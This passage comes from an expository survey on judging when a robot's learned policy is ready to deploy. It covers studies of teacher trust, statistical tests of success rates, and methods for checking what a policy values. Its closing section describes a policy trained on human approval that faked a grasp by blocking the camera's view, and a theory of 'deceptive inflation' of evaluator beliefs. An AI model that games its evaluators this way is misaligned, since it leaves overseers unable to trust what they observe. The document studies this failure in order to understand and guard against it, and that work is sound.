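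Habibian and colleagues counted a robot arm as ready once its regret fell below 0.2, which typically happened after two to four questions. People deployed the combined-rule arm after about six questions. They never deployed the arm that asked informative questions, so they answered all twelve. People therefore answered about two to four unnecessary questions with the combined-rule arm, compared with about eight to ten with the other arm.

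The paper reports no significance test for this result, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. If nine of the ten people stopped earlier with the same arm and the tenth answered the same number of questions for both, a two-sided sign test would give p ≈ 0.004.

An arm can count as ready and still have some chance of behaving badly, because regret is averaged over all the preferences that are still possible given what the arm has learned. For example, an arm with an 85% chance of behaving perfectly and a 15% chance of losing a full point of reward has a regret of 0.15, so it would count as ready. The standard also works only if the person has settled preferences. One participant kept changing theirs, and the researchers couldn't say when that person's arm was ready.

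A bigger problem is that almost every arm became ready within a few questions, so the experiment barely tests overtrust. Someone who deployed every arm after six questions, without looking at what it did, would have done as well as the participants. The experiment is still good evidence that informative questions can cause undertrust and that the combined rule reduces it.

The combined rule could lead teachers to overtrust the arm, because its questions converge on whatever the arm has learned. If the arm has misjudged how high to carry the dishes, both trajectories will eventually agree on the wrong height. An attentive teacher can see the error, but one who takes agreement as a sign that the lesson is over may deploy the arm anyway. Participants noticed what the cup-sorting arm hadn't learned, but they couldn't choose to deploy it. Habibian and colleagues also don't describe any penalty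 for deploying the dish arm too early or too late.

A much simpler method would have been to have the arm perform its current best trajectory before each deployment decision. The people who never deployed it might then have recognised that the informative questions had worked. In the earlier study with the same type of arm, each robot performed the best trajectory it had learned after the person had answered eight questions. People rated how well this matched what they wanted, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots (p = .233).

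### Which tests help a teacher decide when to stop

Watching the robot perform is useful only if it performs in the right situations. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) compared several ways of showing teachers what a robot could do. The teachers guided the robot by hand instead of judging its proposals, but they also had to decide when it had learned enough.

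Sena and Howard scored the teaching with two measures:

$$\text{efficacy}=\frac{\text{task situations the robot can handle}}{\text{all situations in the task}},\qquad \text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{efficacy}}{\text{number of demonstrations}}$$

They also linked two common teaching failures to mistakes in the teacher's mental model. A teacher who stops while the robot still can't handle part of the task has overestimated it, while one who keeps demonstrating what it can already do has underestimated it.

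In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics taught a small arm to move through a maze from any point in a starting area. Without feedback, they gave as many demonstrations as they thought the robot needed. Most gave too few, and only seven of the 30 achieved reasonably good performance. With feedback, they saw a map after each demonstration that showed the robot's predicted paths from 140 starting points, with successful paths in green and failed ones in red. Everyone then got close to full coverage, and median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference.

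A complete map is rarely possible with a real task. In the second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a larger arm to pick plants from a tray with 100 positions and drop them in a bin. Each worker taught the task three times, for up to 15 minutes each time, and could stop whenever they thought they had given enough demonstrations. Four groups of nine saw different tests:

| What the teacher saw during the session | Mean efficiency | Redundant demonstrations, total | Positions not covered, per session |
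|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 18 |
| The robot repeating the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 23 |
| Tests that the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 18 |
| Tests at the four corners and the centre, after each demonstration | 23.5% | 6 | 31 |

The last column shows the average number of positions per session that the teacher hadn't demonstrated and the robot couldn't handle. Each average is the group's reported total divided by its 27 sessions.

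The fixed tests made teaching significantly more efficient than any alternative. Repeating the last demonstration helped people notice slips, such as picking the wrong plant, but it couldn't show them whether the robot would cope with a new position. Letting people choose the tests helped surprisingly little. These workers knew the job well, but that doesn't seem to be enough to know how to test a robot that is learning it. This supports having someone else choose the final test cases.

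Sena and Howard describe the improvements as roughly 180% in the first experiment and 169% in the second. These figures are the new scores as a percentage of the old ones. The actual increases are about 76% and 68%.

More importantly, the group with the most efficient teaching ended up with the least prepared robots. Teachers can score higher on efficiency by stopping early. Three demonstrations that cover 69 positions score 23%, while six that cover 82 score about 14%, even though the second robot is closer to ready. By the end of a session, robots in the fixed-test group still couldn't handle about three plants in ten.

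Sena and Howard offer two explanations. Teachers may have seen the tests go well and stopped too soon, or they may have run out of time. Each test took about 25 seconds, so a round of five took about two minutes, and seven rounds would have used nearly the whole session. The explanations have opposite implications for deployment. If teachers stopped because five successful tests reassured them, the tests caused overtrust. If they ran out of time, they may have known that the robot wasn't ready. Asking them how many of the 100 plants they expected the robot to pick would have settled which explanation was right.

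### Forecasting success from test results

Few owners will have time to test a robot on every task they might give it. This is especially true of robots that run foundation models, which are large pretrained policies that take an instruction and camera images and can attempt many tasks. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people with little robotics experience use test results to judge such a robot on a task they haven't seen it do.

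They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. The participants considered 16 household tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. For each task, they saw a photograph of the robot before it started and some combination of four types of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate on the task
- the robot's estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- its success rate on a similar task
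- a description of how it had failed on that similar task

Participants rated how confident they were that the robot would succeed and how comfortable they would be with it doing the task at home. They then watched a video of one attempt, which the researchers chose at random so that successes appeared as often as in the original tests.

The data came from published evaluations of three policies. Success rates ranged from one in five to five in five, with a mean of about 66%, so some of the policies were clearly not ready. The researchers presented these real test results as the robot's own predictions. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a robot that reports its competence accurately, not how well a robot can estimate it.

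People were more comfortable with the robot when its success rates were higher. Descriptions of failures did not make them more comfortable, and should not have, because a good description of a failure often gives a person a reason to keep watching. A large majority rated every type of information as useful. The success rate on a similar task was rated useful by the most people (84%), followed by the estimated success rate (79%).

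To measure accuracy, Sheidlower and colleagues counted people as predicting success if they agreed that they were confident in the robot. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved these predictions, and people who had it were right 61.9% of the time. This is unimpressive, since predicting success for every task would be right about 66% of the time on average, and always choosing the outcome that the estimate made more likely would be right about 76% of the time.

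The measure may make people look worse at predicting than they were, because it counts a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. A person who sees that the robot succeeds 60% of the time may reasonably choose "neutral". Asking people directly whether the next attempt would succeed might have produced better results.

Why didn't the success rate on a similar task help, when people valued it so much? The researchers' own list of tasks suggests an answer. Three people who knew nothing about the study's content had chosen the most similar task for each of the 16, based on the skills required. For all four tasks on which the robot usually failed, the similar task had a high success rate:

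| Task | Success rate | Most similar task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door | 20% | Move a can of soup to the refrigerator | 80% |
| Push down a toaster lever | 20% | Close an oven door | 80% |
| Stack one cup on another | 40% | Lift the lid off a pan | 80% |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 40% | Move a salt shaker onto a plate | 75% |

Someone who predicted each outcome from the similar task's success rate alone would expect to be right about 49% of the time across the 16 tasks, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The comparison is not fully representative of real robots, because some pairs, such as the toaster and the oven door, combined results from different policies on different robot arms. But the same policy handled both the can of soup and the bottle of tea, and a reasonable person who had seen it put away the can would probably have trusted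 it with the bottle.

Nineteen participants said they relied on the similar task only to the extent that it resembled the new one. But a task can look similar to a person and still be much harder for the robot.

Sheidlower and colleagues also note a possible sign of overconfidence. When people were most confident in the robot, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one of the 16 tasks had a success rate above 80%. Even someone who gave their highest rating only to the best robots available would not have had a much higher average.

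People wanted more information than a success rate. Thirty-eight wanted more of what they already had, such as results from related tasks. Thirteen wanted real results for the requested task, and eight wanted to watch the robot attempt it repeatedly. Others asked how fast the robot was, how bad a failure could be and whether it could recover from one. People were almost evenly split on whether they preferred real data from similar tasks or the robot's estimates.

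The researchers then asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a real robot arm put cans of soup on a shelf. The arm usually succeeded but regularly dropped or missed a can. These people worried more about damage, including what a falling can would do to a ceramic floor. Three said they would want a robot to be roughly as capable as a person before they used one.

A single percentage doesn't show an owner whether a failed attempt would leave a carrot in the sink or a broken plate on the floor. One participant said an estimate below 70% felt unreliable, but a sensible threshold would differ for carrots and wine glasses.

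### A robot that reports how confident it is

A success rate summarizes many attempts, but a robot can also report its confidence in each decision, which lets a person rely on some decisions and overrule others. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) tested this in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* with 140 people who worked with a simulated robot but did not teach it.

The team searched eight buildings in each of three missions. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. If the person entered a dangerous building without it, they died and the team had to restart the search. Unlike the dish-stacking participants, these people were penalized for both excessive caution and misplaced trust.

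One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Some people received only the robot's verdict. Others also received either its confidence, such as "78% confident", or a report of what each sensor detected.

Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was always right, but they helped a great deal when it was faulty. People made the correct decision 71.9% of the time without an explanation, 87.0% with sensor reports and 91.9% with statements of the robot's confidence. They completed 52% of missions without an explanation and over 90% with either kind of explanation.

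But the share of the robot's recommendations that people followed did not change significantly. This looks odd until one separates good advice from bad. According to Wang and colleagues, the robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time, or one time in six. If $a$ is how often people followed correct advice and $b$ is how often they followed wrong advice, then roughly

$$\text{advice followed}=\tfrac56a+\tfrac16b,\qquad \text{correct decisions}=\tfrac56a+\tfrac16(1-b)$$

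The reported averages then give estimates of $a$ and $b$, on the assumption that errors made up one sixth of the decisions in every group:

| Faulty robot | Trust in its ability (1–7) | All advice followed | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.31 | 74% | 78% | 43% |
| Sensor reports | 6.07 | 82% | 91% | 67% |
| Stated confidence | 6.15 | 85% | 96% | 72% |

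With explanations, people followed more of the robot's good advice and less of its bad advice. These changes partly cancel out in the total amount of advice followed, so that total is a poor measure of whether people rely on a robot appropriately. Obeying the robot every time would have made people right about 83% of the time. People without explanations did worse than that. People who knew the robot's confidence did better, so they must have chosen fairly well when to overrule it.

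People made much better decisions with explanations, but their trust ratings for the faulty and perfect robots barely differed. Without explanations, people gave the faulty robot 4.31 and the perfect one 6.39. When both robots stated their confidence, the ratings were 6.15 and 6.18. The ratings alone would therefore be a misleading measure of whether people could tell a faulty robot from a perfect one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful. This is plausible, since a robot that signals which of its answers are doubtful is more useful than one that makes the same errors without warning.

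However, the benefit depends on accurate warnings. The faulty robot's confidence usually fell when it made a mistake, because readings from its microphone or chemical sensor conflicted with those from the broken camera. A learned policy may have no second source of evidence and may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The robot's estimates in the study by Sheidlower and colleagues were also accurate, because they were real test results. Neither experiment tested how people respond to a robot that systematically overstates its ability.

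Stated confidence also gave people a false sense of insight. Those who saw it reported understanding the robot's decision-making much better than people without explanations did, although they couldn't learn from a percentage how the robot reached its decision. They could tell when to put on protective gear, but they had no way of knowing that the camera was broken, and a teacher needs to know about such faults to fix them.

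These people also decided building by building, and the robot never worked unsupervised, so they could overrule a doubtful action. A teacher who deploys the robot gives up that chance. Stated confidence could still help after deployment if the robot stopped and asked for help when its confidence was low, provided someone was available to answer.

### The missing experiment

To test whether judging proposals helps teachers decide well when to deploy a robot, researchers should include robots that are not ready to be deployed. They could prepare pairs of dish-stacking arms that handle plates equally well and make similar proposals about them. One arm in each pair would be ready for the whole job, and the other would have a flaw that doesn't show with plates, such as gripping thin glass too hard. Teachers would not know which arm they had.

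In some pairs, an attentive teacher should be able to see the gap in the proposals. In others, the gap should appear only with objects that never came up during teaching. No teacher could detect the second kind of gap from the proposals alone, so participants would need options besides yes or no, such as asking for a test with an object of their choice or deploying the arm for plates only.

Both kinds of mistake should cost something. Suppose that half the arms are ready. A teacher earns 3 points for deploying a ready arm, loses 9 for deploying an unready one and gets nothing for keeping an arm in training:

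| Ready arms deployed | Unready arms deployed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −3.00 |
| 90% | 80% | −2.25 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.50 |

A method of choosing questions that raises trust in every arm would move teachers towards the top of this table, while one that informs them would move them towards the bottom. Both would have looked successful in the dish-stacking experiment, because almost all the arms were ready. A small charge for each question would also discourage people from teaching indefinitely to avoid a decision.

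Researchers should test each deployed arm on new objects chosen by someone other than the teacher and base the score on its performance. If teachers deploy about 20% of unready arms, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 independent decisions about such arms for each method compared.

The experiment should compare informative questions, the combined rule, and the combined rule followed by a fixed set of tests like the one the nursery workers saw. It should also include people who never teach the arm and see only its test results. If they decide when to let the arm act alone as well as the teachers do, judging proposals may still be a good way to train a robot, but it would not give teachers special insight into that decision.

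## Statistical tests of whether a learned policy is ready

Suppose a household wants a dish arm that succeeds at least 95% of the time, and a teacher has just watched the arm stack twelve plates without dropping one. Those twelve successes don't show that the arm is reliable enough, because an arm that drops more than one plate in five could do the same with a little luck. Even this comparison assumes that the attempts were a fair test, and the proposals in a teaching session usually aren't.

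### What a run of successes can justify

An arm that succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $p^n$. For twelve attempts, this is 28% if $p$ is 0.9 but only 1.4% if $p$ is 0.7. The usual convention is to reject any value of $p$ that would make such a good result less than 5% likely. The lowest value that survives is the one-sided 95% lower bound:

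$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes, with no failures | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.78 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 |

The last row matches the standard suggested earlier for the dish arm, at most one breakage in a thousand. If each attempt took 25 seconds, as a test did in Sena and Howard's nursery experiment, the arm would have to stack dishes for about 21 hours without breaking any.

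One failure in 12 attempts lowers the bound from 0.78 to about 0.66. An arm that has failed once needs 93 attempts instead of 59 to reach a bound of 0.95.

The "95%" means that an engineer who calculated such bounds for many robots would set them too high at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that one particular arm's success rate is above its bound. To get that probability, the engineer has to assume beforehand how likely each success rate is. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) treats every success rate as equally likely before the trials. On that assumption, twelve successes make it 95% probable that the arm's success rate is above 0.79, so the two methods nearly agree here.

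Researchers rarely run enough trials to establish a high lower bound on a policy's success rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 to 60 trials per setting is usual. The number is small because a person has to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) runs ten trials for each method and task, and gives an interval of 0.72 to 1.00 for a perfect score. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, also runs ten trials per task. It estimates an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

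Published bounds also follow different conventions. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2%, whereas the formula above gives 86.1%. The bounds differ because the survey's interval is two-sided, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

These papers at least state their uncertainty. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) finds that one programme of blind comparisons across seven institutions reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The review also quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

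### Why proposals are a poor sample

The formula assumes that every attempt comes from the same policy. If the arm updates after each verdict, twelve proposals come from twelve different policies. The early ones probably came from worse policies, so the full record may understate what the arm can do now. But an update can also make the policy worse. Ayub and colleagues' robot, for example, forgot old objects as it learned new ones. Many proposals also aren't attempts to do the job well. When the arm shows two trajectories to compare, it may be showing one that it rates lower.

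The choice of situations matters just as much. Suppose 80% of a household's dishes are plates, which the arm stacks correctly 99% of the time, and 20% are bowls, which it stacks correctly half the time. Its overall success rate is about 89%. If the arm is unsure about bowls and uses them in three proposals out of four, the teacher sees it succeed about 62% of the time. If the teacher chooses the situations and always picks familiar plates, the teacher sees it succeed 99% of the time. More proposals of the same kind wouldn't help either teacher. They could correct for the mixture by estimating the success rates for plates and bowls separately, but only if they knew that the difference mattered.

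The rule for when to stop testing also affects how likely an arm is to pass. If the teacher plans exactly three trials, an arm that succeeds 70% of the time and doesn't improve has a 34% chance of passing all three. If the teacher instead watches up to twelve trials and stops as soon as three in a row succeed, the same arm has about a 91% chance of passing. Even an arm that fails half the time has a 58% chance under this second rule.

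The 91% comes from working out the chance $a_n$ that $n$ trials contain no run of three successes. Such a sequence starts with a failure, with one success and then a failure, or with two successes and then a failure, so

$$a_n=0.3\,a_{n-1}+0.21\,a_{n-2}+0.147\,a_{n-3},\qquad a_0=a_1=a_2=1$$

This gives $a_{12}\approx 0.09$.

Repeating a formal test until the arm passes makes it more likely that the teacher will trust an arm that isn't ready. Suppose the teacher requires 59 successes in a row, and after any failure teaches the arm some more and restarts the test. An arm whose true success rate stays at 95% has about a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten. To keep that overall chance below 5%, a teacher who expects to need ten tests should limit the chance of passing each one to 0.5%, which means requiring 104 successes in a row.

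### Testing under the conditions of use

A fair test starts by freezing the policy. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) then ask the engineer to write down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting situations before running any trials. This rules out running the robot until enough attempts have gone well. The trials must also be independent and take place under the same conditions throughout, so testing can't continue through a sunset that changes the light.

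One tested policy pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It was trained with only the cup on the table. When other objects were on the table but none were red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gives a lower bound of 0.641 on its success rate. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, for a lower bound of 0.035. An owner who needs a 60% success rate could therefore accept the robot when the cup is the only red object in view, but not when there is a second one.

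Here the researchers had guessed which setting would cause trouble, but in simulation the effects were harder to predict. Changing the object's colour did little harm when the robot lifted a cube, yet it made the policy much worse in another task. So someone who has watched the arm stack white plates can't safely assume that it will stack blue ones.

Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter bound than the formula above. Their method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the bound. This gives an error rate of exactly 5% and makes the fullest use of a small sample. But if a robot succeeds in all twelve trials, a random number above 0.95 gives a lower bound of 1, which implies that the robot never fails. Although the method is valid on average over many uses, an owner making one decision about one robot would do better with the plain formula.

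Conditions can also change unintentionally. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the lab, the policy failed all eight attempts from the same positions. At the old success rate, eight failures in a row would happen about twice in ten thousand times, so the earlier result, though sound for the old lab, no longer applied.

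Even the count of successes can be uncertain, because observers may disagree about what counts as one. Three researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria in advance. They also recommend having someone other than the demonstrator run the evaluation, since people who have worked closely with a robot know how to set up a scene so that it succeeds. A teacher who tests their own robot could bias the result this way without realising it.

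A large number of trials can also make a test seem to cover more than it does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the robot tried rather than how many attempts it made. If the dish arm lifts each of five new bowls twenty times, the household has a hundred attempts but has learned about only five bowls. Pooling results across tasks can similarly hide a failure. With equal trials per task, an arm that always succeeds at nine tasks and never at the tenth has a pooled success rate of 90%.

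### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Running a fixed number of trials wastes effort when the first ten already make the answer obvious. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues developed a test called STEP, which compares two policies and lets the engineer check the result after every pair of trials. The engineer first sets an acceptable chance of a false conclusion, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials, such as 50 per policy. STEP divides the 5% evenly over the 50 checks, making another 0.1 percentage points available at each check, and calculates in advance which scores would justify stopping. An ordinary fixed-size test produced too many false conclusions when the researchers repeated it after every trial.

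Two versions of a towel-folding policy, one trained for much longer than the other, succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have needed only 19 trials of each version to tell them apart. In a spill-cleaning task, one policy succeeded 80% of the time with familiar objects and 28% of the time with an unfamiliar towel and mug, and eight trials per condition were enough to detect the difference.

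Small differences take many trials to detect. Two carrot-moving policies succeeded 68% and 76% of the time over 100 trials each, and STEP rightly reached no conclusion. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 trials per policy. A teacher who feels sure that the last hour of teaching raised the arm's success rate by a few points probably has very little evidence for it.

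The same group's later method, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, score each attempt from 0 to 1 and keep a running total that works like a gambler's capital. It starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the program updates it:

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\,\big(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score of each policy, and $\xi$ is a stake between 0 and 1, which the program sets using only earlier results. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the capital reaches 20. In their tests, this needed up to 70% fewer trials than a method that fixes the number of trials in advance.

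Both methods show which of two policies is better, but the better one may still be unfit for use. The betting idea can also test a single policy against a standard. Suppose the household requires a success rate above 90%. The tester could multiply the capital by 1.1 after each success and by 0.1 after each failure. At a true success rate of 90%, the average factor is $0.9\times1.1+0.1\times0.1=1$, so the bet is fair, and at any lower rate it is unfavourable. If the arm never fails, the capital reaches 20 after 32 trials. A fixed-size test needs only 29, but the betting test lets the tester check the result after every trial. With one early failure, the betting test needs 57 trials, compared with 46 in a fixed-size test planned to allow one failure. The policy must still stay frozen, and the test situations must still represent the household's dishes.

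Partial credit speeds up comparisons, but it can overrate a policy that rarely finishes the task. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies flipped a pancake in all 23 attempts but finished the whole task in only four. Generous credit for the flip would make this policy look decent to a household, even though the household wants the pancake on a plate.

### Letting the robot decide that it has seen enough

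A robot can also estimate for itself whether it needs more teaching. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) argue in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people often find it hard to tell whether a policy matches what they want, so the robot should take over this part of the decision. Their robot learns from demonstrations, but the method needs only a probability distribution over what the person might want, which comparisons can also provide.

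The program draws many possible reward functions from this distribution. For each one, it calculates how much its current policy would lose compared with the best possible policy, and divides by how much a policy that acts at random would lose:

$$\text{normalised regret}=\frac{V^*-V^{\text{robot}}}{V^*-V^{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 0 means the policy is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The program sorts the results, finds the value that 95% of them don't exceed, and adds a margin because it has only a sample of the possible rewards. If this figure is below a limit the person chose, the robot announces that it has had enough demonstrations.

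The dish arm's toy formula shows how this works. The teacher's first answer left the weight on gentleness, $w$, somewhere between 0.44 and 1. Suppose the arm plans to use trajectory B and every remaining value of $w$ is equally likely. B is best for $w$ up to 0.6, and above that C is better by $0.5w-0.3$. At the 95th percentile, $w=0.97$, C is better by about 0.19. If a random policy picks A, B or C with equal probability, the normalised regret is about 0.66. If the limit is 0.3, the arm should keep asking.

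This test is stricter than the one Habibian and colleagues used in the dish-stacking experiment, which was based on average regret. An arm with a 15% chance of losing a full point would have passed their test, but it would fail this one because its 95th-percentile regret is a full point.

In simulated navigation and driving tasks, the method stopped at the right time in nearly every case. Trinh and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that stops once several consecutive demonstrations leave the policy unchanged. That rule was significantly less accurate, because similar demonstrations can leave even a wrong policy unchanged. A teacher who stops when the arm's proposals no longer change makes the same mistake. Testing the policy on demonstrations held back from training was about as accurate as the method but needed more demonstrations. Older mathematical bounds also give a guarantee,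 but in a comparable task they required about 180,000 demonstrations for a limit of 0.3.

Eleven people then taught simulated robots in two of the tasks. The method stopped after they had demonstrated an action in about a quarter of the possible situations, while the other rules required demonstrations in 45% to 69% of them. Participants rated the resulting policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, slightly higher than with the other rules, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of their demonstrations, 8% to 14% were flawed. In simulation, the robot was wrongly classified as ready less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about a fifth of the demonstrations were flawed.

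The method assumes that the robot and the person describe the task with the same features, so an arm with no feature for fragility could announce too soon that it is ready. It also assumes that the robot can carry out the behaviour it has chosen. The arm may be certain that the household wants the glasses on the top shelf and still drop them on the way. Low calculated regret is therefore a good reason to stop asking about preferences and start running physical trials.

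### A short test of what the robot values

Testing a robot's behaviour takes many trials because one success proves little about the next attempt. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, describe a method, which they compare to a driving test, that needs far fewer questions because it assumes more about the robot. It assumes that the robot is rational, meaning it always picks the action that scores best by its own reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the robot shares with the person.

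In the toy example, the teacher's true weight is 0.8 and the best trajectory is C. The tester needs to ask only one question, whether the arm prefers B or C. If it prefers C, its weight must be above 0.6, and every weight above 0.6 also puts C ahead of A. This takes fewer questions than learning the weight would, because the tester doesn't need its exact value. In general, the program lists all the comparisons that a well-aligned robot must get right and removes those that follow from others. For a small simulated island with a goal and dangerous water, this left two questions.

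The guarantee depends on the assumptions. Brown and colleagues show that if the tester can only see which action the robot takes, a pass can't prove exact alignment, since the robot might act differently the next time. A neural network that controls a real arm may also output a preference for C when queried and then move in some other way, which this test wouldn't detect.

The tester must also know what the person wants. For a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues estimated this from the person's comparisons. Of the many tests they tried with simulated people, the best classified every robot correctly, and one of these used only six questions. In a pilot, a test built from real people's comparisons was 72% accurate. That is too low for deciding whether to leave a robot unsupervised, but a robot that fails such a test clearly needs a closer look.

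### What a success count leaves out

Even a well-planned test measures only how often a policy works, without showing how it does the task. The dish arm might straighten its stack by pushing each plate against the side of the cupboard. It could then pass 59 trials in that cupboard and fail on an open shelf. A teacher who sees the push may realise after two plates that the arm depends on the wall. No lower bound would reveal this, because every attempt counts as a success.

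Detailed records help somewhat. Kress-Gazit and colleagues have the evaluator answer a list of yes-or-no questions during each trial, such as whether the robot picked up the spatula or bumped into anything. For the pancake policy, the answers showed that the trouble began after the flip, when the robot had to lift the pancake, but not why. Such descriptions also help owners. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot that warns it might drop a vase, so the owner can stand ready to catch it.

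When the task involves a person, the success rate may depend on who that person is. Tiezzi, Apicella and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Evaluate Autonomous Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction*, report that their humanoid robot's success rate varied among the three people who tested it. They also note that a robot may squeeze an object it receives instead of supporting it from below, which counts as a success but may fail with a different object. They trained a neural network to recognise actions from the robot's joint movements, using recordings of a robot under human remote control, and then used it to score policies' movements. These scores agreed with the real success rates better than the alternatives did. However, the network gives higher scores to movements that resemble the recordings, so it could underrate a good movement that no operator used.

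A teacher may see a strategy that isn't there, and a policy that has learned to get good ratings from its evaluator may look right while doing the wrong thing. But a teacher who suspects, for example, that the arm needs the cupboard wall can have someone else test this by running new trials on an open shelf, with the number of trials fixed in advance. An arm that depends on the wall should fail within the first few.

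## When training for approval misleads the evaluator

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The evaluators saw a hand covering an object, which is what a real grasp can look like from that angle. They couldn't tell that the hand was closer to the camera than the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. OpenAI presents this as a fix for that particular problem, but doesn't report how many clips people had misjudged or how well the robot grasped afterwards.

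The case suggests an objection to relying on a robot's proposals as evidence about its policy. Training for approval changes the policy until people approve of it. If they can't tell real success from apparent success, training tends to favour whichever is easier to produce. The proposals are then no longer neutral evidence, because training has shaped them around the errors this teacher misses.

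### How a false grasp earns approval

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a neural network, the reward predictor, to estimate the reward function from people's comparisons of clips of the robot's behavior. Each clip was one or two seconds long, and people usually took three to five seconds to compare a pair. They judged less than 1% of the robot's experience, and the predictor scored the rest.

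This can happen without any intention to deceive. Early in training, the hand moves mostly at random and sometimes passes in front of the object. If people prefer those clips, the predictor scores that position highly and the policy returns to it. A real grasp would also win approval, but it requires fine motor control, so the policy is likely to learn the false grasp first.

Continued feedback can correct the predictor's mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. An evaluator who sees such a rally during training can rate it lower. More comparisons of the same kind don't correct the false grasp, however, because an evaluator who is fooled by it rates it higher and so makes it more common.

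Suppose 95% of clips of real grasps look right. If training ignored approval, 5% of clips of failed grasps might also look right, and a clip that looks right would multiply the odds of a real grasp by 19. If training for approval raises that 5% to 90%, a clip that looks right multiplies the odds by only 1.06. A teacher who began at even odds should be 95% sure of a real grasp in the first case and 51% sure in the second. Even ten independent clips that all look right would leave the teacher only 63% sure in the second case.

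Some robots have fewer ways to mislead the evaluator than others. Habibian and colleagues' dish-stacking arm learned a few weights on features the program could calculate, such as carrying height. The danger is greater when a flexible network learns the reward and the policy then practises for a long time. In the 2017 project, a simulated robot learned to backflip with less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of practice. That much practice gives the policy many chances to find behaviour that only looks good.

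### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of this problem. Let $G$ be the true value of an episode. The evaluator sees only an observation, such as a clip, and forms a belief about what happened. $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value they expect on that belief. Their verdicts depend on $G_{\text{obs}}$, so with enough comparisons training favours the policy that looks best, which may not be the best one. The evaluator can err in either direction:

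$$E^+=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is overestimation and $E^-$ is underestimation. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with a truly optimal one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy causes more overestimation on average and looks better to the evaluator.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy causes less underestimation on average but is worth less, because it wastes effort on making good behaviour visible. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

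They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal and the optimal policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator, whether or not anything intended it.

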